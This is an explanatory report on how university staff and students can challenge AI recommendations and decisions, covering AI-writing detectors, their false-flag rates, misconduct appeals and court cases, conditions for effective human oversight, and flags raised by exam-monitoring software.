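# How University Staff Can Contest or Override AI Recommendations and Decisions

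## Recommendations, decisions and the ways to challenge them

Universities use artificial intelligence (AI) to flag suspected misconduct, watch examinations, mark work, sort applications and predict which students will drop out. Some also use it to review what their staff teach. Most of these systems pass their output to an employee, who in principle decides what happens next. How much protection this gives depends on whether staff can reject that output in practice, and on what students and staff can do after a decision goes against them.

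Suppose an AI-writing detector, software that estimates how much of a text an AI wrote, gives a student's essay a score of 70%. The lecturer marking it can ignore the score, look for other evidence, talk to the student or refer the case to the misconduct office. The score alone is not enough to decide between these options. ITPro Today's *What To Do When You're Accused of AI Cheating* points out that a detector's score is a hunch based on statistical patterns, not evidence in the usual sense. Even the chief product officer of Turnitin, which sells such a detector, thinks the first step should be a conversation, and Brown University advises its instructors to use scores as conversation starters. The University at Albany's *Respond to suspicions of student cheating with AI* also recommends giving students the benefit of the doubt, because they may sincerely believe that a particular use of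 AI was acceptable.

Michigan Public's *Teachers are using software to see if students used AI* (2025) describes one schoolteacher's routine for checking an AI detector's results. He runs every essay through GPTZero and treats a score above 50% as a reason to open the revision history. If the history shows few edits and very little writing time, he asks the student about it. He estimates that students who used AI admit it roughly 75% of the time, and they then have to rewrite the essay for less credit. Some of the students who deny using AI will be telling the truth.

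### When a recommendation becomes a decision

For that teacher, the score is a recommendation, meaning an AI output, such as a flag, a ranking or a draft mark, that a person should consider before deciding. An automated decision takes effect without a person weighing the case, for example if software docked the mark of every essay scoring above 70%. An override occurs when someone with the authority to do so sets the output aside or changes it.

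The distinction is clear on paper and much less clear in an office. Suppose the lecturer refers every flagged essay to the misconduct office without reading it again. She has made each decision, formally, but the detector's threshold has determined all of them. The EDPS's *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), a briefing by the European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees data protection in the EU's own institutions, treats a process like hers as equivalent to an automated one if she accepts the output mainly because a machine produced it. Some researchers call this "quasi-automation". The briefing's example is a tool that Durham police used to rate suspects' risk of reoffending: officers kept the final say on custody and frequently followed the tool anyway. Where staff lean this heavily on recommendations, the EDPS wants the organisation to presume that the system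 is acting on its own and to supervise it accordingly. (Whether the law would count the result as an automated decision is a separate test.)

A high agreement rate does not show whether staff are reviewing AI recommendations or simply accepting them. A lecturer who upholds 98 out of 100 flags from a detector may have examined each one and found it correct, or may have examined none. Telling these cases apart requires a blind check, in which someone who has not seen the AI output makes a second judgment. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends auditing a sample of agreements for rubber-stamping, which requires a log of what the AI recommended, what the person decided and why. Most organisations would think to review the disagreements, but rubber-stamped decisions are among the agreements.

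Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output when one's own check would have shown it wrong. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, studies of older automation found that people overlooked problems a system had failed to flag and also acted on its bad advice. A lecturer could pass a ghost-written essay because a detection tool gave it a low score, or act on a high score against a student who did nothing wrong. According to the report, the size of the bias seems to vary with the task, the interface and the user's accountability.

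Carelessness only partly explains automation bias. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) notes that the bias is most likely when a system usually performs well, because it is then rational to focus on other things. This becomes a habit if nothing bad happens for a while. Professional expertise does not reliably prevent it either. In *Why do experts miss AI’s errors?*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) found that Greek schoolteachers corrected an unfairly harsh mark less when it was labelled as coming from an AI.

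The French data protection authority, CNIL (2024), warns that some people make the opposite error and reject a system's suggestions on principle. It adds that human intervention can produce worse results than the system would alone. The override rate by itself therefore doesn't show whether staff are using good judgment.

### Four points at which to challenge a system

Contestation here means any challenge to an AI-based decision, or to the use of the system at all, by the people it affects or the people who must apply it. A challenge can come at four points, and different people hold the power at each.

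Before the university buys the system, senior managers and procurement staff have most of the say. Any influence academic staff have comes through shared governance, the principle that they take part in university decisions and have the main say on teaching. They may sit on a senate or an elected committee, or bargain through a union. In 2025 the American Association of University Professors (AAUP) recommended that committees of academics, other staff and students, elected by their constituencies, review AI procurement and policy. An individual lecturer can do little at this stage, which is unfortunate because rejecting a system before it is bought avoids later disputes over its use.

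The position reverses once someone must decide on an output. The lecturer, examiner, admissions tutor or student adviser can then override it, and senior managers may never hear of the case. This power is real only if the employer grants it openly. The EDPS's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026), a self-assessment list for EU institutions, asks whether the task description explicitly mentions overriding the system. For high-stakes matters such as disciplinary proceedings, it calls for more than one person to review the case independently, with a set procedure for resolving disagreements between them.

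Once a decision has been made, the person it affects can appeal, which means formally asking someone else to reconsider it. An internal panel normally hears the appeal first. The person may then be able to go to a court or an ombudsman, such as the Office of the Independent Adjudicator (OIA), which handles student complaints in England and Wales. These bodies usually decline to remake an academic judgment, meaning one that requires academic expertise, such as a mark. They are more willing to consider whether the university followed a fair procedure.

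An appeal requires a procedure, but *The Due Process Deficit*, a 2026 audit of 79 US universities by Teleki, Choi and colleagues, found that most published no guidance on how staff reach a misconduct finding from a detector's output, whether a human must review that output or what recourse the student has. The audit covered only public documents, so unpublished procedures may exist, but a student can hardly use a procedure she cannot find. Grundy argues in *The Unfairness of AI-Flagged Academic Misconduct Investigations in UK Universities* that a suspicion which begins with an AI flag can contaminate the whole investigation. An appeal can repeat this fault if the panel, like the lecturer, starts from the 70% score.

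Finally, staff can challenge a tool's continued use. An override or a successful appeal corrects one case, but the next student still faces the same detector with the same threshold. Only the people who control the contract and the settings can change that, though staff, students and outsiders can press them to. *Catching the wrong students* (2026), an article from the UK higher education think tank HEPI, urges universities to stop using detection as a primary basis for misconduct cases until the tools have been independently validated. Some universities have gone further. Vanderbilt University switched off Turnitin's detector in 2023, and Curtin University in Australia announced that it would do the same from 1 January 2026, according to CAQA's *The problem that no one can outsource to an algorithm*, a consultancy's blog post.

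Staff who handle the outputs are often the first to notice a pattern, and the EDPS checklist would give them a "stop-the-line" authority, borrowed from manufacturing, to halt an entire system over a suspected systemic fault without risk of reprisal. Under the checklist, a system that needs frequent human intervention to avoid harm should also not go into service until it is fixed. By that standard, many justified overrides count against the system, however well the staff performed. Someone still has to read the override records, because a committee that sees only yearly totals will learn of harm to individuals late, a weakness that *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* attributes to aggregate oversight in general.

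### The educator as user and as subject

In the examples so far, a system assesses a student and the lecturer decides what to do about it. Systems can also assess educators, by scoring their performance or checking their course materials. Library Learning Space relays the OIA's summary of a small case of this kind. An MBA student complained that dissertation feedback was too generic and cited a detection tool as showing that AI had written part of it. The university denied this and said that such tools are not conclusive, an argument that an accused student would also want to make.

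A user sees the output first and can override it, while a subject may learn of it only from its consequences and has to persuade someone else to act, through an appeal, a grievance or a union. Most research on oversight is about the user. *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions* (2026) objects to this emphasis and argues that when a decision has serious consequences for someone else, the soundness of the user's judgment is not the only central question. It adds that even a conscientious user makes that judgment after the system has shifted their attention and confidence.

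A single lecturer can hold both positions at once, sometimes because of the monitoring meant to check the system. The EDPS checklist calls for a record of every override and of how often operators agree with one another. Those records help to find a faulty detector, but they also let a manager see which lecturer disagrees with it most. Sterz and colleagues worry that people who know they must report an override, and doubt they could explain it well, may let a bad output stand. Requiring a written reason for agreements too, as *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* suggests, would at least remove the incentive to agree just to avoid extra work. It would also add paperwork to every flag, and lecturers short of time might well fill it in without much thought.

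### Four conditions for effective oversight

Human oversight means the arrangements by which people watch an AI system and can correct or stop it. Sterz and colleagues take its main purpose to be reducing risk, which they say a person can do reliably only under four conditions. She needs causal power, meaning that some action available to her would avert the harm, and epistemic access, meaning that she knows the harm is likely and which action would avert it. She also needs self-control, meaning that she is able to carry the action through, and fitting intentions, meaning that she wants to do so. They define an overseer as effective if and only if she meets all four conditions.

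An overseer has power if they can make a real difference to the system or its effects, even without a stop button. The paper suggests that, for a tool that assesses university applications, it might be enough if the overseer can disregard a recommendation and report problems to the supplier. A "pseudo-option", a control that changes nothing, does not count. A lecturer would have only a pseudo-option if she could mark a flag as "no concern" after the software had already opened a misconduct case. The EDPS describes a similar problem on a national scale in 2020, when the English exams regulator Ofqual used an algorithm to standardise school-leaving grades, on which university places depend. About 40% of students received lower grades than their teachers had predicted, and Ofqual's external advisory group had no power to alter how the regulator applied the algorithm. Overseers can also lose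 power informally. Advisers in Polish job centres had the authority to override a system that sorted the unemployed into categories, but some local managers discouraged or forbade it.

A lecturer lacks the knowledge to oversee an AI detector if she reads its score of "70%" as the chance that her student cheated. Some detectors report the likelihood that AI was involved, and others report the share of the text that resembles AI writing. Neither figure is the probability of misconduct, which also depends on what the assignment allowed. An overseer needs to know only enough about the system to recognise a risk and choose a remedy. Many academics may lack even that knowledge. Teleki and colleagues cite a survey in which 68% of faculty respondents said their institutions had not prepared them for AI-related teaching challenges. Adding an explanation to each score does not reliably solve the problem.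 The EDPS describes an experiment in which 220 clinicians chose treatments less accurately when a wrong recommendation came with a simple explanation.

Self-control is the ability to decide on any of the available actions and follow through. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025), which asked domain experts to check AI marks, describes it as being in charge of one's own doing, which a tired or drunk overseer is not. A more ordinary case at a university is an employee reviewing the fortieth exam recording of the day, whose mind has wandered by the time the important moment comes. This problem differs from a shortage of time. Sterz and colleagues list time pressure as a threat to power and knowledge, and exhaustion as a threat to self-control and knowledge. A later deadline helps a rushed marker, but the reviewer of recordings needs a shorter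 shift or a change of task.

The fourth condition, fitting intentions, requires that the overseer wants to reduce the risk and gives due weight to everyone's interests. The paper's example is a racist who oversees a university admissions system and overrides it whenever it ranks people of colour highly. He has power, knowledge and self-control, but uses them to do harm. Milder failures are probably far more common. An admissions tutor's duty to fill every place may conflict with the duty to guard against unfair rankings, and the employer usually rewards filling places. Researchers at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre ran experiments with 1,400 professionals in hiring and lending. The EDPS reports that participants were no more inclined to follow a fair system's recommendations than an unfair one's, and tended to put the company's interests ahead of fairness.

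On this account, the first three conditions in the definition together make a person morally responsible for an outcome. A university that gives a lecturer an override button but no information about the detector's errors therefore cannot fairly hold her responsible for missing a false flag. Some experimental evidence supports the connection. In *Don't blame me* (2026), overseers who had no meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable and less causally linked to a drone crash than those who had one. These are reported feelings after a drone exercise, which is very different from a misconduct hearing, but they suggest that taking away someone's power may also weaken her sense of knowing what is going on.

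The four conditions are a loose standard. Sterz and colleagues offer a conceptual argument without measurements, and they treat effectiveness as a matter of degree without saying how much is enough in a given setting. They do say that the definition extends to other roles around an AI system, so it can be used at all four points of challenge. For example, an appeal panel that cannot see how the detector reached its score lacks knowledge, as the lecturer did, and a procurement committee whose advice the university may ignore lacks power.

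## AI-writing detectors and misconduct hearings: Australian Catholic University and Adelphi University

A lecturer can check much less of an AI-writing detector's output than of an older plagiarism report. The English High Court judgment *R (Mustafa) v Office of the Independent Adjudicator for Higher Education* (Males, 2013) describes how Queen Mary University of London used Turnitin's text-matching software. The program compared each essay with a database of published material and other papers and reported the overlap as a percentage. Staff looked through the reports for cases of concern, and an academic then decided whether the overlap was plagiarism. The percentage alone did not show whether a student had plagiarised, since a high figure could come from properly quoted passages. But the academic and anyone who heard an appeal could compare the essay with the matching source.

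An AI-writing detector usually cannot identify a source document, because a chatbot composes its text afresh. The law firm Steptoe explains that detectors look instead for patterns such as uniform sentence structure, which people also produce. Turnitin's detector highlights the passages it classes as AI-written and gives their share of the text as a percentage, but a reader who doubts the highlighting has nothing to compare it with. *University wrongly accuses students of using artificial intelligence to cheat* (Bergin, 2025) reports that after the detector highlighted 84% of a paramedic student's essay at Australian Catholic University (ACU), he asked for further evidence and the university sent him the same essay without the highlighting.

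### How many flags are false

With no source to inspect, the lecturer has to rely on the detector's error rates, which are easy to misread. Suppose a university runs 10,000 essays through a detector that catches 80% of AI-written work and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. The chance that a flagged essay is AI-written then depends on how many of the 10,000 essays were AI-written.

| | If 10% are AI-written | If 2% are AI-written |
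|---|---|---|
| AI-written essays | 1,000 | 200 |
| Correct flags (80% of these) | 800 | 160 |
| Other essays | 9,000 | 9,800 |
| False flags (1% of these) | 90 | 98 |
| False flags as a share of all flags | 90 of 890, about 10% | 98 of 258, about 38% |

The detector is equally good in both columns, but the right-hand one has less AI writing for it to catch and slightly more honest work for it to flag by mistake. If a share *p* of essays are AI-written, and the detector catches a share *r* of them and wrongly flags a share *f* of the rest, the false share of flags is *f*(1 − *p*) / [*f*(1 − *p*) + *rp*]. A 1% false-positive rate therefore doesn't mean that 99% of flagged students cheated. To judge how likely a flag is to be right, a lecturer needs to know roughly how common AI writing is on her course, and she may have little idea.

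The University of Melbourne's staff guidance page, *Turnitin's AI writing detection tool*, reports Turnitin's own test results from August 2023. The detector caught 84.2% of AI-written documents in a test on about 7,000 documents. It wrongly flagged 0.7% of 800,000 papers from before 2019, which Turnitin assumed were written by humans. At these rates, about 7% of flags would be false if 10% of essays were AI-written, and about 29% if 2% were. These figures come from the company that sells the detector, and they are old. Chatbots have changed considerably since 2023, and Turnitin has recognised that its detector needs to catch a wider range of paraphrasing and rewriting tools.

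A small error rate per essay also adds up over a degree. If errors fell at random, a student who wrote 30 honest essays would have about a 26% chance of at least one false flag at the 1% rate. But the errors probably cluster. Melbourne warns its staff that false positives are more likely when a student's style is regular or formulaic, so some honest students may face repeated false flags while most face none.

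Further evidence can improve these odds quickly if it is independent of the score. Suppose that, in the 2% case, non-existent references turn up in half of the AI-written essays and in 5% of the others, where students have muddled their sources. Among flagged essays with such references, about 80 would be AI-written and 5 honest, so the share of false flags would fall from 38% to about 6%. A marker's feeling that the essay "sounds like AI" would help far less, because she is probably reacting to the same smooth, predictable prose that set off the detector.

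### Thousands of referrals at Australian Catholic University

According to internal documents obtained by the ABC, the Australian broadcaster Bergin was reporting for, ACU recorded nearly 6,000 misconduct allegations in 2024. About 90% of the referrals related to AI. Tania Broadley, a deputy vice-chancellor, called the figures "substantially overstated". She said the university had dismissed about a quarter of all referrals after investigation, and about half of all confirmed breaches involved AI. She would not comment on how many students the university had wrongly accused.

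These figures are hard to reconcile. If 90% of the 6,000 referrals concerned AI, only about 600 concerned anything else. For those 600 to make up half of the confirmed breaches, there could be at most about 1,200 confirmed breaches, a fifth of the referrals. Another quarter were dismissed, so more than half would have ended in some other way, perhaps as minor cases, or still be unresolved. Alternatively, the internal figures may be too high, as Broadley says, or investigators may often have confirmed a different breach from the one alleged. The dismissal rate also doesn't measure how often the detector was wrong, because a panel can clear a guilty student for lack of evidence or find against an innocent one.

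ACU's written instructions to lecturers were sensible while the detector was in use. According to ACU's *Identifying AI use in misconduct cases*, the lecturer in charge of a unit lodged each suspected case. Lecturers could treat the detector's score as an initial flag but not as their only evidence, and the university stressed the need for more evidence when the score was below 20%, where false positives are more common. It suggested looking for fabricated references or quotations, incorrect information, material slightly off the topic, very short editing times and an absence of typing errors. Some of these signs are much stronger evidence than others. Anyone can check whether a reference exists, but a careful student with a spellchecker will also produce work without typing errors.

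Emails and documents obtained by the ABC indicate that ACU regularly relied on the detector's report alone, but Broadley says that the university immediately dismissed any case in which the report was the sole evidence. Even if she is right, that safeguard would not catch a referral that added one piece of weak evidence to the score, and students would still be accused before their cases were dismissed. Students told Bergin that they had to prove their innocence. Academic integrity officers asked some for handwritten notes and internet search histories, a practice that Broadley said had since ended.

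An accusation could harm a student before anyone reached a finding. Madeleine, a final-year nursing student, waited six months for ACU to clear her, and during that time her transcript read "results withheld". She believes this was partly why she got no graduate position. Other students also described waiting months. The university's complaints team told one that ten weeks was well within the time allowed for issuing an infringement, and cited high volumes and too few staff. Broadley acknowledged that investigations "were not always as timely as they should have been" and said that the process had improved. Louisiana State University also had delays. It received 1,488 misconduct cases of all kinds in autumn 2025 and still had 693 open in mid-January, according to WBRZ's *Navigating AI, students flagged for misconduct wait for hearing* (2026). One first-year student there had no credit for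 her course while she waited, and feared losing two scholarships.

Lecturers were unhappy too. Leah Kaufmann, an ACU academic and vice-president of the National Tertiary Education Union, told Bergin that staff were struggling to keep up, few knew much about AI, and university policies on it were either missing or changing every semester. In Sterz and colleagues' terms, lecturers had the power to stop a case by not lodging it, but often lacked the knowledge to tell when they should.

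ACU (2025) told staff on 12 March that it would turn off the AI indicator from 17 March. It described the change as a pilot and said it followed thorough consultation. Internal documents seen by the ABC suggest that the university had known of problems with the tool for more than a year. Lecturers kept the text-matching report and could still refer suspected AI use if they had their own evidence, so accusations continued. In September a student complained online that AI was suspected of making up a heart rate in an assignment, and asked how else one could write a heart rate. Removing a faulty detector ends its false flags, but lecturers who rely on instinct also make errors, at a rate nobody publishes.

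### Why the University of Melbourne kept its detector

The University of Melbourne has the same detector and almost the same rule about evidence, but has drawn the opposite conclusion. It argues on its staff page that much of the criticism concerns poor-quality free online detectors, and that Turnitin trained its detector on about two decades of student writing, deliberately including second-language writers. It also thinks critics wrongly assume that a high score automatically leads to an allegation. Before making one, staff must find other evidence, such as false references, a marked difference from the student's earlier work or odd file metadata. They may talk to the student, but must not make an allegation in that first conversation.

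This is a fair defence if staff do look for other evidence and what they find is substantial. *The Algorithm on Trial*, an article in the University of Melbourne Student Union's magazine, *Farrago*, describes a case in which the other evidence was inconsistent referencing. Turnitin had classed more than half of a student's essay as AI-generated, and the university made the allegation four months after the student submitted it. The online hearing lasted about five minutes. By the student's account, the panel asked only whether there was any reason the writing might have come up as AI-generated, and remarked on how unreliable the detection technology was. The university dropped the case the following week. Staff did eventually override the score, but the student's account suggests that a conversation in the first month could have brought out most of what the hearing did.

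The union's advocacy service says that many allegations in 2023 rested solely on the score. It says staff training and policy reforms in 2025 have improved matters, but it still considers the tool too unreliable to be the only basis for raising a concern. An anonymous tutor told Farrago that the detector tends to flag students who learned English as a second language and were taught to write in a highly structured way. The tutor said the rule also fails because markers are paid for 30 minutes per essay, while a proper analysis of whether AI wrote it takes about two hours. The tutor added that backlogs of several months put pressure on markers not to send too many cases forward. That pressure may spare some innocent students, but without anyone having examined the evidence.

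### Newby v. Adelphi: an appeal to the same officer

A student who cannot get a finding reversed inside the university may challenge it in court. Marber (2026), in *Matter of Newby v Adelphi Univ*, annulled a misconduct finding by Adelphi University, a private university on Long Island, New York, on 28 January. Orion Newby, who has autism and belonged to an Adelphi support programme, wrote a history essay in his first term with help from one of the programme's tutors. Turnitin gave the essay an AI score of 100%. His professor, Micah Oelze, gave it a zero and spoke to Newby, who denied using AI to write it. Oelze then sent a report to the academic integrity officer, Michael Lacombe. Newby responded with written objections and results from two other detectors, both showing a 0% chance of AI writing.

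On 3 December 2024 Lacombe notified Newby that Oelze had found him responsible. Newby had to attend a plagiarism workshop within 30 days or face a hold on his registration. The next day Oelze emailed Newby in some surprise. The professor thought he had only made a report, and he had expected Lacombe's team in the integrity office to examine the file and make its own decision, but the system seemed to treat a student as responsible unless he contested the claim again. Newby appealed to Lacombe, as the notice instructed. Lacombe rejected the appeal two days later, writing that a group of academics had reviewed the report and that Oelze's evidence met their standards.

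Newby sued under Article 78, the New York procedure for challenging administrative decisions, which the schoolteacher Sheri Lederman had earlier used to contest her performance score. In an Article 78 case against a private university, the court decides whether the university acted arbitrarily or failed to substantially follow its own rules, without retrying the accusation. Marber held that the professor's email at least undermined the charge, so the finding and the refusal of the appeal had no valid basis.

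She also held that Adelphi had broken its own rules. Its student bill of rights promised students an adviser of their choice, but Newby had none. Adelphi argued that only its separate academic integrity code applied, but she found nothing that exempted academic integrity cases from the general code. Lacombe had not considered the results from the other two detectors. He had also both issued the finding and decided the appeal against it, which in her view made the right of appeal meaningless. She ordered Adelphi to expunge the violation from Newby's record and rescinded the sanction. Newby had also requested repayment of tuition fees, but she did not order it.

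The judgment leaves open whether Newby used AI and whether Turnitin's detector works. According to Newsday, Adelphi told the court that the tool was reliable and that Oelze had relied on ten years' experience of marking. Oelze said that he had not treated the score as conclusive. His other reasons, Newsday reports, were that the essay was too advanced for a first-year student, strayed from the focus of the course, lacked required details and cited works he hadn't assigned. He had done much of what ACU and Melbourne ask of their lecturers, but the court still overturned the finding because of how the university handled it afterwards. Newby's own evidence was not strong, since a 0% score from one detector has the same weakness as a 100% score from another. Marber faulted Adelphi for ignoring that evidence, but this doesn't mean the court found it convincing.

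Most students cannot afford to sue over a wrong decision. Newby's family spent over $100,000 to overturn his penalty, a workshop and a mark on his record, according to Dagens PS's *Skolan sade att jag AI-fuskade*, which draws on a report in *The Times*. His lawyer now represents other students with similar complaints around the United States.

### Two other appeals: Minnesota and Houston

The University of Minnesota gave an accused student a much fuller process, which a federal court upheld. Haishan Yang, a doctoral student, sat an eight-hour exam in August 2024 that banned AI tools. According to a law firm's summary, LCW's *Federal Court Upholds University's Disciplinary Process in AI Misconduct Case* (2025), the graders thought that his answers differed from his earlier writing and contained ideas the course had not covered. They then compared the answers with ChatGPT's and found near-identical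 examples and phrasing. Yang submitted a 35-page defence. At a hearing before a panel of five academics and students, he had an advocate, presented evidence and questioned witnesses. The panel unanimously found against him, and a vice provost upheld his expulsion on appeal.

In October 2025, a federal court held in *Yang v. Neprash* that this satisfied due process, the constitutional guarantee of fair procedure that binds public universities. Mealey's *Due Process Claim Dismissed In Expelled Student's AI Cheating Case* (2025) reports that the court dismissed Yang's claim that the expulsion was arbitrary with prejudice, so he cannot bring that claim again. The Minnesota Court of Appeals also upheld the expulsion, on 2 February 2026. Brown's *U of M expulsion over alleged AI cheating upheld on appeal* (2026) reports that the panel relied on the graders' ability to recognise AI writing, on irrelevant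 sources and missing citations, and on inconsistencies in Yang's testimony, but not on an AI-probability score that the hearing had admitted over his objection.

A hearing can follow a good procedure and still rely on weak evidence. The ChatGPT comparison at least gave Yang two texts to read side by side, which a detector score does not. The comparison would be stronger evidence if someone had checked how closely honest candidates' answers to the same questions resemble ChatGPT's. Yang's advocate tried to generate new ChatGPT answers during the hearing, but the chair stopped him because the panel did not create new evidence there. A student who wants such a test has to run it beforehand and submit the results.

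At the University of Houston-Downtown, a student won without going to court. FOX 26's *Senior at UH Downtown prevails after being accused of handing in assignments* reports that Mark Pieterson, a business student, got an F from his music appreciation professor for journal entries and discussion posts that the professor had judged to be AI-generated. The professor rejected his first appeal and the department chair rejected his second. A committee of four deans then found for him, citing concerns about the reliability and consistency of the evidence. Going back to the accusing professor is a poor first appeal because the professor has already rejected the student's explanation, though it is a reasonable way to correct a slip quickly. Adelphi had no stage like the deans' committee, so Newby had to pay to go to court.

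### Academic judgment in England and Wales

By law, the OIA cannot consider a student's complaint to the extent that it relates to an academic judgment. The OIA's *Complaints we can and cannot review (Rule 4 and Rule 5)* explains that this term does not cover every judgment an academic makes. It excludes judgments about the fairness of a procedure, the facts of a complaint, the way a university considered the evidence and whether there are signs of bias. Deciding whether work contains plagiarism is normally a matter of academic judgment, but the OIA insists that the decision must be based on evidence.

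The High Court had considered this boundary in the Mustafa case. Hazim Mustafa had copied from websites and cited them, but used almost no quotation marks. Mr Justice Males held that deciding whether this was plagiarism involved academic judgment, so the OIA had been right not to reopen it. He said that some plagiarism findings need no such judgment, as when a student hands in a whole article from the internet and the software shows a 100% match. He also thought the OIA might still consider a complaint that a university had reached its finding by an unfair process.

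An AI finding fits neither of his examples well. Unlike a 100% text match, a 100% score from a detector doesn't show anyone a copied article, so it still needs interpretation. Subject experts may not have the expertise to interpret it. Dickinson (2025) argues in *Academic judgement?* that a great historian is not necessarily an expert on language models. He found university policies that class the extent of AI-generated content as a matter of academic judgment, and he fears that this makes guesswork impossible to challenge. The OIA's definition partly addresses this problem by excluding from academic judgment any opinion given outside an academic's area of competence.

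When Dickinson wrote in May 2025, he could find no published OIA case on the point. On 15 July the OIA released six summaries of complaints about AI, as Times Higher Education's *Students win plagiarism appeals over generative AI detection tool* reports. The OIA's *Casework note*, released with the summaries, says that the burden of proof is on the university, not the student. The university should share all relevant evidence, including detector reports, and its decision-makers should understand the software's limits and give clear reasons. The OIA can enforce much of this without deciding who wrote the essay.

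One of the complaints in the OIA's *AI and academic misconduct* series came from an autistic student who had received a mark of zero. The same software had flagged one of the student's earlier essays, which the university had accepted was written without AI. The OIA was satisfied that the panel had engaged with the essay and had not simply followed the score. It still upheld the complaint because the panel had not properly considered the student's planning notes, had relied on comparisons with other essays that it had not shared, and had not given sufficient reasons. The university reconsidered the case and found no misconduct.

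A weak case remains weak if the university replaces a detector score with an oral examination, or viva. An international student who did poorly in a viva said that too much time had passed since the coursework. The OIA upheld the student's complaint because the university had relied on the viva alone, had shared no evidence beforehand and had asked about the subject but not about how the student had done the work. In another case, a panel claimed that a student had admitted using AI to translate and paraphrase, but the OIA found that the transcript recorded only that the student had used Google to find synonyms. The panel had also failed to consider whether Turnitin's detector might be less reliable for non-native English speakers.

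Even when an essay contains false references, the university needs to explain why it rejects the student's account of them. One postgraduate said the false references in their essay were recording errors, and produced the correct sources and earlier drafts. The university treated the references as a strong sign of AI use without saying why it found this evidence unpersuasive. It agreed to reconsider after questions from the OIA. The OIA rejected a complaint from another student, who had admitted in a viva to using AI in a dissertation without declaring it. In that case, the university had applied a clear policy and considered draft notes and the student's replies as well as the admission.

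The OIA publishes summaries for the lessons in them, so they don't show how often students win. The OIA's *Operating Report 2025* records 4,234 complaints across all subjects in 2025, with 20% of outcomes favourable to the student. The OIA's *Sharing learning from complaints* describes complaints about AI misconduct as "a small but growing number", and the OIA said that AI had not been an area of rapid growth in its casework. The casework note suggests that students may be less likely to complain when the penalty is light, as Newby's workshop was, so the small number of complaints doesn't necessarily mean that universities rarely make mistakes.

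### What a lecturer can do at each stage

A lecturer has the most freedom before she refers a case. At ACU and Melbourne, a detector score alone does not justify a case, so a lecturer who has no other evidence can decline to refer the essay and mark it on its merits, including marking it down if it is vague or badly argued. ACU also lets the lecturer in charge make a finding of "poor academic practice" in minor cases. This spares the student a long investigation but makes the lecturer both accuser and judge, so she should be at least as careful about the evidence as a panel.

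If the score worries her, she can look for evidence that does not depend on it. Checking whether the references exist takes minutes. Melbourne allows staff to ask for drafts and notes and to discuss the work with the student, as long as they do not make an allegation. It is best to have this conversation soon, while the student still remembers the essay. It should cover how the student worked as well as the content, because asking only about content was one of the faults the OIA found. All this takes time, and a university that pays markers for 30 minutes per essay is in effect asking them to do it unpaid or skip it.

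When she refers a case, she can include in the report any evidence in the student's favour, such as a formulaic style or a plausible set of drafts. She should also find out whether her report counts as an allegation or a finding, which Oelze learned only from the notice to his student. If she later doubts the charge, she can write to the person deciding it. Oelze wrote only to Newby, who filed the email with his lawsuit the following July. If Oelze had also sent his objection to Lacombe, Adelphi might have reopened the case itself. If the appeal comes back to her, as Pieterson's did to his professor, she can ask for a colleague to hear it.

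A lecturer on a misconduct panel can ask what evidence remains without the detector's score, and whether the student has seen all of it. If the student hasn't, she can ask for an adjournment. If the others still want to find the student guilty, she can vote against and ask for her reasons to be recorded. The majority may well outvote her, but the OIA expects universities to keep accurate records so that students can appeal effectively, and an appeal panel could use her written dissent to see where the evidence was weak.

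## Warnings sent to staff: exam monitoring and dropout-risk scores

Online exam monitoring and dropout-prediction software both send warnings to staff, and both rely on staff having time to look into them. A lecturer who doubts an AI-writing detector can at least reread the essay, but exam monitoring produces a long video of every student, and a dropout score predicts something that has not happened yet.

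### How exam-monitoring software raises a flag

Exam-monitoring software, also called online proctoring, monitors students taking exams at home. It often has access to the student's camera, microphone and web browser, according to Higher Ed Dive, a trade news site. The software measures things that may accompany cheating, because it cannot observe intent. Typically, one algorithm finds the student's face in the webcam picture and estimates which way it is pointing, while others track noise and movement in the room. If a measurement crosses a set limit, for example because the student looked away from the screen for several seconds, the program marks that moment in the recording. The instructor can then go straight to the marked moments instead of watching the whole exam.

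A student flagged for looking away may have been reading notes taped to the wall, or thinking. *ProctorU to Discontinue Exam Integrity Services That Rely Exclusively on AI* (2021), a statement from ProctorU's parent company, Meazure Learning, gives a student who keeps rubbing their eyes and a barking dog as examples of meaningless flags. Anyone who watched the clip would dismiss either flag within seconds. Stricter limits would catch more students who cheat, but would also produce more of these meaningless flags.

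### Why ProctorU stopped selling AI-only monitoring

Until 2021, ProctorU sold a service that recorded exams, flagged possible violations and left the review to the university. On 24 May that year, it announced that it would stop selling the service and have trained human proctors cover every session. According to its own data, universities and testing bodies had reviewed only about 11% of the sessions its AI tools flagged.

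ProctorU also cites a University of Iowa audit, which found that faculty had reviewed 14% of flagged sessions. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, describes the same figure as the share of faculty members who looked at their results from Proctorio, a rival product. These two shares can differ, because a few instructors with large classes could account for most of the sessions. ProctorU also had a commercial reason to publicise low review rates, since it sells human proctoring. Still, the 11% figure reflects badly on its own customers and on a product it had been selling, so the company had little reason to exaggerate it.

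Neither figure shows what happened to the students whose recordings nobody watched. EFF believes that instructors punished students on the basis of unreviewed flags, perhaps in most cases. ProctorU's chief executive, Scott McFarland, spoke of "record-and-ignore" proctoring, which suggests that most flags led to nothing. The review rates are consistent with both accounts, and also with a third in which instructors sensibly opened only the few most suspicious sessions.

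Workload explains much of the neglect. ProctorU estimates that reviewing the recordings of one 60-minute exam for 150 students can take nine hours. That is 3.6 minutes per student, which assumes that the instructor skips nearly all of the footage. Four such exams would take about a working week. eCampus News' *ProctorU ends use of software-driven online proctoring* (2021) notes that universities had adopted AI-based proctoring to save instructors' time. It takes less time than watching every minute, but an instructor who previously supervised one room for an hour may now spend nine hours reviewing recordings.

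Staff need guidance as well as time to review recordings reliably. In guidance quoted by ProctorU, two testing-industry associations accept that recording an exam can make it more secure than no supervision, provided that someone actually reviews all the videos and the reviewers have detailed information on how to identify suspicious behaviour. The software has already labelled a clip suspicious before an untrained instructor sees it, which makes automation bias more likely. A university could measure this bias by mixing in unflagged clips without telling reviewers which clips were flagged, but only on a sample, because the check would add to the nine hours.

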